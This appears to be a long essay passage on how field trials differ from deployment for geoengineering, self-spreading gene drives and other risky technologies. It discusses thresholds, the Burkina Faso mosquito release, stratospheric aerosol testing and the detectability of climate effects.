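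Trials and deployments can differ despite the paradox, just as a heap differs from a grain even though nobody can say which grain made the difference. But any exact threshold is arbitrary in the sense that it separates two almost identical activities. A threshold of 10⁻⁶ W/m², for example, does not correspond to any special change in the atmosphere.

An arbitrary line between experiment and deployment often does no harm. A speed limit of 50 is no more correct than one of 49, but drivers need to know the limit before they set out, and a law against driving "too fast" would leave them to guess. A research team likewise needs to know which rules apply before it buys a balloon, and a car company needs to know which permit to apply for in California, which issues separate ones for testing and deploying automated vehicles. An arbitrary line causes trouble if organisers can split a large project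 into small ones that each fall below it. Regulators can reduce this problem by applying the limit to the combined size of those projects.

The exact position of the line sometimes makes no difference. On the figures that Keith and colleagues give, the climate response test has about a thousand times the total forcing of the next largest experiment on their list. A regulator could draw the line anywhere between those two and classify every experiment on the list the same way. The position would matter if other researchers designed experiments that fall between those two, which they could do.

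Scaling up makes vagueness more dangerous because it produces the kind of series the paradox describes, in which each step is slightly larger than the last and reasonable given the last one's results. A programme can follow van de Poel's advice faithfully and arrive at a deployment that nobody decided on. Even an arbitrary threshold helps, provided that somebody must make a fresh decision on reaching it. Keith and colleagues would have politicians, rather than research managers, decide whether to move from field research to gradual deployment. Keith and colleagues can hardly distinguish a climate response test from a deployment, so the sensible time for that decision is before the first such test, and they do ask for a more political and international process at that point. If politicians decide that early, the blurred boundary between later tests and deployment matters less.

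### Tests that escape the research rules

Geoengineers usually want their work to count as research, because there are exceptions for research like the one in decision X/33. Developers of digital technology often have the opposite incentive, because a company can often test a product on the public without the approval of an ethics board. University scientists normally need that approval to experiment on people, and the board can stop their study.

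Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, argues that nothing justifies holding company experiments to different rules from university ones. Company tests can also be dangerous, as when an experimental self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. Universities, like companies, run experiments in streets and online, and both kinds of research can be motivated by profit, social problems or curiosity. Mollen also considers whether scientists have special duties because the public pays them or because science depends on public trust. He answers that companies depend on public roads and public trust too, and that government bodies often escape the rules although taxpayers fund them. He admits that this part of his case is inconclusive.

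Mollen also argues that uneven rules invite evasion. Facebook once altered how many positive and negative posts some users saw, without their knowledge, to find out whether the mood of their own posts would change. Researchers at Cornell University then worked with the data, and Cornell's ethics board decided that no review was necessary because the data already existed. Mollen does not accuse the researchers of dodging review, but others could make the same arrangement in order to avoid it.

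The argument establishes an inconsistency, but relaxing the rules for universities would also remove it. Mollen concedes this, and also that there is little evidence that ethics rules prevent harm. He would still rather extend protection than withdraw it, which seems right for tests that endanger people who never agreed to take part. Some legislators have begun to extend it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, attaches conditions to certain real-world tests.

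Solar geoengineering has a similar gap. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding five small outdoor experiments and has appointed an independent committee to oversee them. But Talati (2025), a member of that committee, points out in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that the agency can oversee only the work it pays for. Talati contrasts this with Stardust Solutions, a start-up that has raised $60 million and plans to sell a patented particle to governments. By December 2025 the company had published nothing about its outdoor activity. Outsiders who do not know how much it has released, or what it measured, cannot tell whether it has been running experiments.

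## Trials of organisms that spread by themselves

Organisms can multiply after release, but most genetic modifications soon disappear from a wild population because natural selection removes genes that burden their carriers. A gene drive can spread even when it is a burden. Its main proposed use is against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures in UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*.

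### How a gene drive spreads

Insects, like people, carry their chromosomes in pairs and pass on one from each pair. A gene on only one of the two therefore reaches half the offspring on average. The best-known kind of gene drive, a homing drive, changes this in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. It contains the genes for CRISPR, which consists of an enzyme that cuts DNA and a guide that leads the enzyme to a chosen sequence. The enzyme cuts the partner chromosome at the position matching the drive's own. The cell often repairs the cut by using the chromosome that carries the drive as a template, which copies the drive across. Both chromosomes then carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and the copying repeats in the cells that produce their own eggs and sperm.

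The homing efficiency, P, is the probability that a cut ends in copying. An insect with one copy of the drive passes it to (1 + P)/2 of its offspring. If P is 0.9, 95% of the offspring inherit the drive, compared with half for an ordinary gene.

In a hypothetical release, ten modified insects, each with two copies of a gene, join 990 wild ones, and all mate at random. The modified version makes up 1% of the copies of that gene in the next generation. An ordinary gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers would stay at about 1%. A gene drive also converts a fraction P of the ordinary copies it is paired with, so a share of q in one generation becomes q + Pq(1 − q) in the next. If P is 0.9, the share rises from 1% to 3.6% after two more generations, 12% after four, 37% after six, 80% after eight and 99% after ten.

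If the modification reduced its carriers' offspring by a tenth, the ordinary gene would fall to about a third of 1% over the same ten generations, but the drive would still spread. While a drive is rare, almost every copy is paired with the wild version of the gene, and the number of copies grows by a factor of f(1 + P) per generation, where f is the carriers' fitness relative to wild insects. The drive spreads if this factor is more than one, so with P at 0.9 it would spread even if carriers lost 47% of their offspring.

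### When the trial is already the release

Some gene drives are self-sustaining, meaning they are intended to persist indefinitely. A field trial of such a drive may amount to full deployment. The organisers can choose one village, a hundred insects and a closing date, but these choices do not limit where the insects' descendants spread, how many there are or how long they persist.

The danger depends on how many insects it takes to establish a drive. In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) simulated a population of 500 animals that mate at random. They released 15 animals with two copies of a drive that reduced fitness by 10%, and set the homing efficiency at 0.5, near the low end of the 0.37 to 0.99 range that most experiments had reported. On average, the drive peaked at about 35% of the gene copies. Releasing ten animals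 was nearly always enough to establish it. They then divided the 500 animals into five linked populations and released the drive in one. When one animal moved between populations every two generations, the drive almost always reached a frequency of 10% in at least one of the others.

A cell sometimes repairs a drive's cut by joining the loose ends. This usually leaves a small mutation that makes the gene resistant, because the enzyme no longer recognises the sequence. Some wild animals already carry such mutations. Several earlier papers had suggested that resistance would stop a drive in the wild. Noble and colleagues agreed that it would keep a drive from reaching every animal and would eventually displace it, but in their simulations it acted too slowly to keep the drive out. By the time resistance displaced the drive, the drive and the mutations it had caused had together permanently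 altered most of the population. To keep the drive's average peak frequency below 10%, more than half the gene copies had to be resistant before the release. A survey of wild flour beetles had found that an average of about 10% were resistant.

Fitness costs also made little difference. Even at a homing efficiency of 0.5, the average peak fell below 30% only once carriers lost a fifth of their offspring. Large families slightly reduce the risk of spread, because a small release is more likely to die out by chance when a few parents produce most of the next generation. Noble and colleagues' correction raises the threshold from ten animals to roughly thirty for *Anopheles gambiae*, the main malaria mosquito in Africa.

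These figures come from a simple model, so the exact number is unreliable. The model has no seasons and no geography beyond the five populations, and it assumes that laboratory insects compete for mates as well as wild ones do, which they may not. It also covers only drives that alter a population. A drive that suppresses one, for example by making females sterile, might wipe out the local insects before any of them left. Still, even if the true threshold were ten times higher, it would be far below the numbers that field teams release.

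Resistance is also an awkward safeguard because it is the main obstacle to a useful drive, so developers are trying to eliminate it. According to NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*, scientists reported in December 2025 that a drive targeting a gene females need to reproduce had eliminated caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae* without producing resistance. As such designs improve, people will be less able to count on resistance to end an accident.

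An escape need not be a disaster. Noble and colleagues thought most laboratory drives were unlikely to cause ecological changes, and worried more about public anger, which could delay work against malaria. An escaped drive could expose a whole species without causing harm. But the organisers would have to know the drive was harmless before the first release, because they could not use a small trial to find out.

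### Drives with built-in limits

Geneticists have proposed several ways to limit a gene drive trial to part of a species. Noble, Min and colleagues (2019), in *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations*, describe one that splits the drive into parts on separate chromosomes. Suppose the parts are A, B and C, and C carries the useful trait. C copies itself only in animals that also have B, and B only in animals that also have A. Nothing copies A, so it is inherited like an ordinary gene and becomes rarer if it reduces its carriers' survival or reproduction. As A disappears, B stops copying itself and becomes rarer too, and then C does, so designers can control how long the drive spreads by choosing the number of parts.

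A daisy-chain drive is limited mainly in time, and it stays in one place only if it disappears before carriers travel far, so experts disagree about how to classify it. WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) lists daisy chains among the designs that stay local, with the caveat that this depends on the number of parts, on migration and on the burden to carriers. *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines for the molecular characterisation*, a review of the European Food Safety Authority's guidance, lists them among the designs that do not stay local. A trial of a daisy chain can show whether the trait works in wild insects for some generations, but not what happens over hundreds of generations, because the drive will have disappeared by then.

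Other designs spread only if they start at a high frequency. In the type called underdominance, hybrids between modified and wild insects do worse than either parent strain. When the modified insects are rare, most of them mate with wild ones, have weak hybrid offspring and die out, and the same happens to the wild insects when the modified ones are common. WHO puts the threshold frequency for such systems at 25% or higher. In a population of a million wild mosquitoes, the organisers would have to add at least 333,000 modified ones, so a few that strayed into the next valley would not establish the modification there. The organisers could probably also reverse the change by releasing enough wild insects to push the frequency of modified ones back below the threshold.

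A high threshold seems the best containment available, because it limits the spread itself and does not depend on the insects staying where the team put them. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*, assessed newer designs that also rely on thresholds. The drawback of a high threshold is that somebody must breed and release huge numbers of insects in every place that needs protection. De Haas, Kläy and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling daisy quorum drive*, explain that a drive with a low threshold is easy to introduce but can spread beyond its target, while one with a high threshold is harder to introduce but easier to confine. They modelled a compromise that starts as a daisy chain and later acquires a high threshold.

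A trial of a limited drive tests the real product if its developers mean to deploy that same drive, and a larger programme then does the same thing in more places. If they mean to deploy a self-sustaining drive later, the trial tests the trait, the breeding and the monitoring, but not the self-sustaining spread that makes the final product risky.

In a trial on an isolated island, geography rather than the insect's design contains the drive. The team can therefore test a self-sustaining drive in the wild, which no other method on this list allows. But Noble and colleagues warned of a high likelihood of spread across borders even from "ostensibly isolated islands", and in their model one migrant every other generation was enough for the drive to spread. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) discusses New Zealand, which in 2016 announced a programme to eliminate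 its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. The possums came from Australia, where they are native wildlife. A possum drive that reached Australia in a single shipping container could destroy populations that Australians want to keep. An island trial also shows little about how a drive would move through a continent of connected populations.

The most cautious method is to release insects with no drive, beginning with sterile males, which mate but have few or no surviving offspring. Male mosquitoes do not bite, and the genetic modification disappears soon after the last release. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*, an account by the coordinator of the fieldwork, describes the aims of such a release at Bana, a village in Burkina Faso. The team wanted to find out how long the males survived, whether they joined mating swarms, how far they flew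 and how many wild mosquitoes there were. These findings would help in planning the release of a drive, but they are not evidence about how a drive spreads or what it does to an ecosystem.

### The phased pathway and the European rules

WHO recommends four phases for most modified mosquitoes. Phase 1 takes place in laboratories and indoor cages. Phase 2 uses a large outdoor cage or a small release at a site where geography or climate limits the mosquitoes' movement. Phase 3 is a series of larger open releases, which eventually measure whether fewer people fall ill. WHO acknowledges that these trials are in effect a limited deployment. Phase 4 is routine use with continued monitoring. National authorities decide at each step whether to go on.

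The guidance departs from this plan for self-sustaining drives that spread from low numbers. Where the target species lives nearby, insects escaping through a torn net could start the release, so WHO advises regulators to treat an outdoor cage as the first field release. It describes the rest of the testing as "a continuum of expanding releases", because the later phases may no longer be distinct. The first release should be small and in an isolated place, but the most important step is a strict decision on whether to move the insects outdoors at all. WHO cites biological pest control as a precedent, in which scientists release a foreign predator or parasite and expect it to stay. It also suggests considering a self-limiting version first to gain experience.

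In the ordinary pathway, whether anybody is exposed to the next phase depends on the results of the last one. With a low-threshold gene drive, the insects may spread into the next phase whatever the results are. WHO warns against ending a trial without cause after the first small release, because scientists would then miss the longer-term effects. Being able to stop is part of the case for holding other kinds of trial, but stopping this kind would mostly end the observation, and the drive would continue to spread.

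European law relies on a similar boundary. The EU's Directive 2001/18 has one procedure for releasing modified organisms for experiments and another for placing them on the market. For an experiment, the organisers submit a risk assessment and a monitoring plan to the authority of the country where the release will take place. Other member states may comment, but that country decides. All member states are involved in consent to market an organism. This consent is valid throughout the Union for up to ten years at a time, and the holder must keep monitoring. The preamble's step-by-step principle, which resembles van de Poel's condition on scaling up, allows containment to be loosened only if the earlier steps support it.

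Separate procedures for experiments and for placing on the market suit a plot of modified maize, which a farmer can plough under, but a self-sustaining gene drive fits neither well. One country could approve an experiment whose insects then settled in neighbouring countries, which had been entitled only to comment. The directive also defines placing on the market as making an organism available to third parties, whether for payment or free. A health ministry that bred its own mosquitoes and released them across the country might never do that. At least on the directive's wording, its campaign could count as an experiment for as long as it lasted, which is another example of the weakness of sorting releases by purpose.

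### Burkina Faso

The longest series of field releases on the way to a gene drive took place in Burkina Faso and ended in August 2025 without the release of a drive. It was run by Target Malaria, a research consortium led by Imperial College London that had worked in the country since 2012. The consortium followed the cautious order, starting with sterile male mosquitoes in 2019. The next step was a "male bias" strain, whose males father mostly sons. This modification is inherited in the ordinary way and fades over the generations.

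The national biosafety agency authorised the release on 11 July 2025, and the environmental agency gave a favourable opinion four days later. On 11 August the team released the males in the village of Souroukoudingan. IRSS, the Burkinabè institute that ran the work, stated in *Release of genetically modified mosquitoes* (2025) that the villagers had agreed and that the modification should neither persist nor spread outside the area. Press accounts put the number of insects at either 16,000 (ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito*, 2025) or 75,000 (West Africa Weekly's *Burkina Faso Bans Gates-Backed GM Mosquito Experiments, Samples To Be Destroyed Nationwide*).

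A week later the authorities suspended the project and sealed the buildings that held the mosquitoes. On 22 August the research ministry ended the project and announced that all remaining samples would be destroyed (APA News, *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*). Accounts of the reasons differ. UA.News lists biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) describes a disinformation campaign that led to a raid on the laboratories. *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project* (Pulselive Kenya) points to a military government that wants to reduce foreign influence. Opponents also disputed the villagers' consent, and the African Centre for Biodiversity accused the project of intimidation in a 2025 press release.

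The government changed its mind six weeks after its own agency had approved the release, and it could still act on the change. Officials could seal the buildings and destroy the stock, and the modification carried by the males already in the village should die out. If those males had carried a self-sustaining drive, the same order would have closed the laboratories but left the drive in the wild. A trial of such a drive therefore needs both a government's approval at the time of release and some reason to think that later governments, and those of neighbouring countries, will accept a decision they can't undo.

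Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito, according to UA.News, and Target Malaria hopes to hold field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is common. Scientists in Uganda are studying the male-bias strain in containment. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports that researchers at a conference in Arusha in June 2026 called drive mosquitoes that cannot transmit malaria a promising tool for Tanzania. A month earlier, about 50 experts from 15 African countries had met in Accra to discuss how to regulate such work.

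Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to own the data and make the final decision. He has also asked who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release. There are few ways to stop one. A developer cannot recall a gene drive after release, just as an AI developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Geneticists have proposed second drives that would overwrite or disable the first, but in 2021 WHO reported laboratory successes with some of these methods only in fruit flies. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* adds that a second drive of this kind would leave the CRISPR system in the wild population, so even if it worked, it would not restore the original insects.

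## Effects that appear only at full scale

A self-sustaining gene drive is hard to test because a small release can grow into a large one. With many other technologies, a small trial stays small and hurts nobody, but it shows little about the effect people worry about most, because that effect is absent or too faint to detect until use approaches full scale. Such a trial may find no harm only because it is small.

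### Why a small trial can miss an effect

One reason a small trial can miss an effect is that the effect (the signal) may be smaller than the ordinary variation around it (the noise). Suppose a council lowers the speed limit on a street that has between two and eight accidents a year, and the lower limit prevents one accident in ten. The council would struggle to notice, because the number of accidents already changes by more than that from year to year.

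An effect may also appear only above a threshold. A frozen pond that holds two skaters may give way under fifty, and the two can't tell from their own skating how many it would take. Or the technology may interact with what is already there, including residue from its earlier use. A sack of fertiliser raises the yield of a poor field, but if a field has had a sack every year for twenty years, much of the next one may wash into the river.

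Small trials can miss effects that take years to appear. A roof coating that cracks after fifteen winters will pass a two-year test. Small trials can also miss rare effects. If a lift jams once in a million journeys, an engineer who rides it a thousand times has about one chance in a thousand of seeing it jam, and small drug trials miss rare side effects for the same reason. Finally, other people may change their behaviour in response to full deployment. A shop that cuts prices in one branch may win customers, but if the whole chain cuts prices, its rivals will probably cut theirs too.

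Organisers can detect effects that are slow, rare or hard to distinguish from noise by running a trial for longer or adding participants, because these effects can occur at small scale. Effects that depend on thresholds, interactions with earlier use or the reactions of rivals occur only once use is large enough, so even a thousand repetitions of a small trial would miss them. Stratospheric aerosol injection is a difficult case because it may have several of these problems at once.

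### The argument that only full scale will do

In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that nobody could test stratospheric aerosol injection without carrying it out. They accepted that engineers could test the equipment. An aircraft could release sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into reflective droplets, and instruments could follow the droplets for the first minutes or hours. Their argument was about what happens later, and it can be set out in five steps:

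1. Lasting cooling requires repeated injections into air that already contains droplets from earlier flights. In such air the existing droplets should grow, and large droplets cool the Earth less than small ones.
2. Organisers can therefore find out how much gas they need only by injecting it into an existing cloud of droplets, and nobody can keep such a cloud in one place.
3. A weak forcing changes the climate by less than the weather does, so nobody could distinguish its effects from chance.
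4. A useful test must therefore apply a strong forcing and keep it up for about a decade.
5. A strong forcing over the whole planet for a decade is an implementation of geoengineering, whatever its organisers call it.

Robock and colleagues supported the claim about weak forcing with evidence from volcanoes. Kasatochi in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009 put about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and neither eruption produced a measurable climate response. Pinatubo, which noticeably cooled the planet in 1992, had released about 20 million tonnes. The team took 5 million tonnes a year, equivalent to one Pinatubo every four years, as a realistic scale for geoengineering. In climate simulations, this amount lowered the average temperature but also reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than two billion people. With a much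 smaller amount, any effect on the monsoon would be too small to distinguish from natural variability.

They also rejected confining a test to the Arctic. In their simulations, particles injected there cooled the atmosphere as far south as 30°N, roughly the latitude of Cairo, and weakened the same monsoons.

Local weather varies more than the global average, so the smaller the region, the longer a test must run to detect an effect there. The organisers of a ten-year test could not promise a farming district beforehand that its rains would hold. If the harvest then failed, they would struggle to show whether the test was to blame.

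The conclusion follows if a test has to answer every question that matters before deployment. But someone might reasonably want to know only whether the planet would cool by roughly the expected amount, and a more limited test could be enough for that.

### What happens when the injections stop

Robock and colleagues added that such a test would be hard to stop. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or so, while carbon dioxide stays in the air far longer. While the injections continue, the particles hide part of the warming caused by accumulating greenhouse gases. If the injections end suddenly, the hidden warming appears quickly. In every simulation the team knew of, the climate then warmed much faster than it would have without any injections. This is usually called termination shock. To avoid it, organisers who discovered that their test was doing harm would have to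 keep injecting for a while at a decreasing rate. Industries and workers that depended on the programme would also lobby to keep it going, which is the lock-in that Collingridge feared.

Rapid warming after stopping, known as termination shock, occurs only at full scale. A team that releases ten tonnes of gas and then stops causes no shock, because ten tonnes offset almost no warming. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) states that its programme of small outdoor experiments carries "no risk of termination shock". This is surely right, because ARIA requires the effects of each experiment to disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. But being able to stop small experiments safely does not show that a larger programme could stop as easily.

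The danger of stopping abruptly grows with the amount of warming being masked. In the climate model that the critics of Robock and colleagues used, doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 W/m² and warms the planet by 2.2 °C over about seventy years. If the response is proportional, a test at 0.4 W/m² would mask at most about a quarter of a degree. Ending the test abruptly would be unwelcome but hardly catastrophic, so this danger is a much stronger objection to decades of full deployment than to a ten-year test.

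### How long a smaller test would take

In *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011), MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues replied that a test below full scale could still be useful. They treated the problem as measuring a signal in noise and asked how strong and long a test would have to be.

A small, constant forcing would be hard to tell apart from the gradual warming already under way. They therefore proposed a forcing that goes up and down, for example two years on and two years off, because it would leave a regular pattern in the temperature record. They studied this in a climate model from the UK Met Office, in which they made the sun slightly stronger and weaker over cycles of between 2 and 64 years. Each of the twelve simulations covered 500 years. This gave them the size of the response, and they took the size of the noise from the model's natural variation, which matched real records well.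 The accuracy of a test then follows from a short formula:

σ = 1 / (s · u · √N)

Here σ is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimated response divided by the response. A σ of 0.25 means the estimate is accurate to about ±25%. The term s is the signal-to-noise ratio, the response to a forcing of 1 W/m² divided by the natural variation over one year. The term u is the forcing in W/m², and N is the length of the test in years.

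For the average temperature of the planet, s is about 0.83. With a forcing of 1 W/m² and a target error of 0.25, the square root of N must be 1/(0.83 × 1 × 0.25), or about 4.8, so the test takes about 23 years. With a forcing of 0.1 W/m², it takes about 2,300 years. Because N is under a square root, halving the forcing quadruples the time needed. For rainfall over India, s is only 0.27, and an estimate accurate to within 50% takes about 55 years even at 1 W/m².

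| What the test measures | s | Years for 50% error at 1 W/m² | Years for 25% error at 1 W/m² | Years for 25% error at 0.1 W/m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global average temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 | 2,300 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 | 3,700 |
| Temperature over India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 | 14,700 |
| Rainfall over India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 | 21,900 |

Detecting a change is easier than measuring it. MacMynowski and colleagues count a change as detected with 95% confidence once the response is 1.65 times the error. At 1 W/m², this takes about four years for global temperature. In an area a few hundred kilometres across, it takes more than fifty years for temperature over most of the planet, and longer for rainfall. A farmer therefore could not prove that the test had dried out her fields. But a change too small to detect in fifty years would also be small compared with the droughts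 and floods she already faces.

Keith and colleagues sketched a climate response test that would run for ten years at 0.5 W/m². If it followed the same on-and-off pattern, the formula gives an error of about 76% for global temperature and a detection time of about 16 years, longer than the test itself. Parson's statement that a decade of monitoring could just about detect 10⁻² W/m² looks far too optimistic for temperature, since the formula gives about 40,000 years. Perhaps he was thinking of instruments that measure radiation directly.

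These times are upper limits because they apply to scientists who look at one measurement at a time and know nothing else about the climate. Combining measurements from many regions would shorten the times, but nobody has shown that it would reduce them from centuries to years.

### A bound instead of an estimate

A short test can also be useful without giving an accurate estimate, because it might rule out extreme responses. Similarly, a bathroom scale that is often off by five kilos is too inaccurate to distinguish a 21-kilo suitcase from a 23-kilo one, but it can show that the suitcase does not weigh 60 kilos.

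MacMynowski and colleagues calculated the limit on error after a single decade of forcing at 0.4 W/m², about a tenth of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. With 90% confidence, the true temperature response to a forcing of 3.7 W/m² would exceed the measured response by no more than 1.5 °C. They consider this limit valuable because climate policy depends heavily on unlikely but severe outcomes.

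The bound is rather loose. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated that warming by the time carbon dioxide doubles would very likely be between 1 and 3 °C. If a test measured 2 °C, it would exclude only values above 3.5 °C, which scientists already thought very unlikely. The result also depends on the model that the test is supposed to check, because the team predicted the response to sustained forcing by multiplying the response to short cycles by about 3.5, a ratio from the same simulations. The bound on temperature does not limit the possible effects on rain.

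### What survives of the original argument

A decade-long test at a fraction of the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide could narrow the range of possible temperature responses, and a stronger test could narrow it further. Robock and colleagues therefore overstated their case if they meant that researchers would learn nothing about the climate from a test below full scale.

But the reply addresses only noise. MacMynowski and colleagues simulated a dimmer sun rather than particles, so they could not show how droplets grow in an existing cloud, which they say is a separate problem. They also relied on the response being roughly proportional to the forcing, which held well for the global average in their model but less well for particular places. When they compared their weakest and strongest forcings, rainfall per watt agreed to within 25% over only about a third of the Earth's surface. If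 a monsoon has a threshold, a weaker test might not reach it. The team acknowledges that no short test can detect slow effects, such as changes in ocean circulation.

The two sides also disagree less about the size of a useful test than their language suggests. By the figures Keith and colleagues use, producing a forcing of 0.4 W/m² takes about 1.6 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. This is nearly a third of the 5 million tonnes Robock and colleagues regarded as full scale, and about as much as the Kasatochi eruption released. MacMynowski and colleagues write that such activities "could accurately be described as sub-scale deployment", though they still call them tests. They have therefore shown that a useful test can be smaller than a full deployment, but not that it can avoid being a deployment.

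Even a real deployment would be slow to show its regional effects. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, simulated five ways of injecting particles, such as at the equator only or at several latitudes. All five start in 2035 and cool the planet to the same average temperature, 1 °C above the pre-industrial level. Petchetti and Visioni then trained a statistical program to identify which of the five was in use from each year's climate. It could do so reliably only after 8 to 14 years. It needed measurements from many regions to reach its best accuracy of 87%, compared with 60% for the best single regional measurement and 20% for guessing.

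The study used only three simulations of each strategy, all from one climate model, so the exact dates may change. It also addressed a harder question than whether the planet had cooled. In earlier work it cites, a similar program could detect a single strategy within about a decade and could tell apart uncoordinated injections at seven latitudes within about two years. But people in different countries will care about regional differences, and a weaker test would take longer to reveal them.

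Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) wrote *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* for Stardust, a start-up that plans to sell a patented particle. They concede that experiments too small to affect the climate cannot determine what global use would do to it. Natural variation might hide the regional effects for years or decades, and people might think the system had failed when it was working as designed. It seems just as possible that people would dismiss a real failure as bad weather.

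Their solution is to measure the forcing and adjust it about once a month. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026) describes inferring the forcing from the number and size of the particles in small releases, and measuring it directly only at an intermediate scale of about 0.3 W/m², thirty times the level above which Parson and Keith wanted a moratorium. Monthly adjustment would let operators react quickly to bad news, but it could take decades to learn how rainfall in one region had changed, and until then they would not know whether to raise or lower the forcing.

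### The smallest test that teaches something

The size of a test depends on the question it has to answer. In *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection*, Reflective, an organisation designing such experiments, divides the path from gas to cooling into seven processes and considers four of them well understood. It is less certain about how the gas mixes in an aircraft's wake, how the plume then spreads, and how new particles form. Scientists could study the spreading without releasing gas, by sending up pairs of balloons tied together, cutting the cord and tracking how fast they drift apart. To study the other two, Reflective is considering releasing about ten tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which it expects would cool the planet by no more than a millionth of a degree.

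A ten-tonne release would show what happens in the first days or weeks. To follow the droplets for months as they grow and spread across a hemisphere, scientists need a cloud they can distinguish from the particles already there. Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* puts the amount at about 25,000 tonnes over one season. One or two converted wide-body jets could carry the daily load of about 250 tonnes. The 2024 eruption of Ruang released roughly twelve times the experiment's total with no measurable effect on the climate.

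This experiment would partly address the problem of droplets growing in an existing cloud, because later flights would release gas into air that already held droplets from earlier flights. But 25,000 tonnes is 1/200 of the annual amount that Robock and colleagues had in mind, so scientists would still have to work out how droplets behave in a much denser cloud. By the same rough scaling as before, the forcing would be about 0.006 W/m². This is between the two thresholds that Parson and Keith proposed, a range for which they suggested no rule.

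The experiment would be harmless to the climate but would look much like the start of a deployment. Reflective says that the aircraft, storage and ground equipment "approach those required for deployment itself", and that a decision to go ahead would probably mean somebody was seriously considering deployment. It also considers the amount provisional and lists a better estimate as the first task.

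ARIA is funding a two-year, £445,000 project on this question, called "Defining the Minimum Scale of an SAI Test", where SAI means stratospheric aerosol injection (SRM360, *UK's ARIA Announces £45m Funding for 21 “Climate Cooling” Research Projects*). Doug MacMartin of Cornell University, who worked with Keith on the 2014 list of field experiments, leads the project. In April 2026, about a year after ARIA announced the funding, its programme director wrote that the programme's most important findings were still to come (Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*).

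At the other end of the range, ARIA's own experiment will expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring all of it back to the ground. The experiment should show how the dust ages, and it satisfies the rule that effects must vanish within a day or be reversible. That rule would exclude an experiment whose droplets had to stay up for months, unless someone could collect them.

Critics of ARIA's programme think small experiments cannot show what full deployment would do. Mike Hulme, a geographer at Cambridge, told SRM360 that solar geoengineering technologies will remain unproven until they are deployed at scale, when it will be too late to repair any harm. O'Loughlin and Visioni (2025), in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, agree that small experiments cannot settle most of the large uncertainties, including what would happen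 to the monsoons. They defend the experiments as a way to correct particular parts of climate models. For example, a release of one tonne of sulphur dioxide from three different set-ups could show how the gas mixes with the surrounding air, which affects how much of it a deployment would need.

This is a good defence of a modest claim. An experiment that corrects the droplet sizes in a model makes the model's forecast of cooling more reliable, and may show that the method works too poorly to be worth using, but it does not test the model's forecast of the monsoon. Even if a small experiment went well, its funder would not learn from it whether geoengineering is safe.

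### Too small to inform or too large to be safe

A field test may be too small for people to learn what they need to know, or so large that its risks are unacceptable. *Socrates Untenured*, a 2020 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls this the research-deployment dilemma and applies it to both gene drives and climate engineering.

A programme could scale up in steps, starting at 0.1 W/m², looking for harm, and then going to 0.2. MacMynowski and colleagues suggest adding a test pattern to a gradual deployment in this way. But by their formula, measuring the temperature response to within 25% would take 2,300 years at the first step. Nobody would wait that long, so the programme would move on before the results were in. The early steps would still be worth taking because they could reveal large surprises, such as unexpected damage to the ozone layer. However, a gradual increase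 over a few decades would go ahead on schedule without first measuring how each step affected regional rainfall.

Some technologies avoid the dilemma because they work on separate units that are each small enough to risk, such as a patient, a bridge, or a field of a crop that does not spread. Doctors can try a vaccine on one person, but nobody can "tent off part of the atmosphere", in the words of Martin Bunzl, a philosopher and one of Robock's co-authors, quoted in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*. When separate units exist, organisers can give one the full dose, which reveals any threshold within that unit, and then add more units to average out the noise.

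Small field trials may miss harms that are rare or slow, and effects that pass from one trial unit, such as a person, to another. Vaccinating one volunteer cannot show whether a vaccine will stop an epidemic. To test that, doctors could use towns as the units, vaccinating most of the people in a few towns and comparing those towns with others.

The right unit therefore depends on what people want the technology to do. If a team wants to protect one coral reef from heat, it can brighten the clouds over that reef at full strength and see whether the water stays cooler. If it wants to cool the planet, a trial over one reef would show how well the spray works on clouds but little about how brightening clouds over whole oceans would affect rain elsewhere. For stratospheric aerosol injection, nobody has found a suitable unit smaller than the Earth, because the winds that spread the particles also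 spread their effects.

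## Models, simulations and natural events in place of field tests

A test of stratospheric aerosol injection small enough to be safe would show little about the climate, so researchers also study substitutes. These include computer models and natural analogues, which are unplanned events that resemble the intervention, such as volcanic eruptions. Car makers use driving simulators and AI companies use closed test environments for similar reasons.

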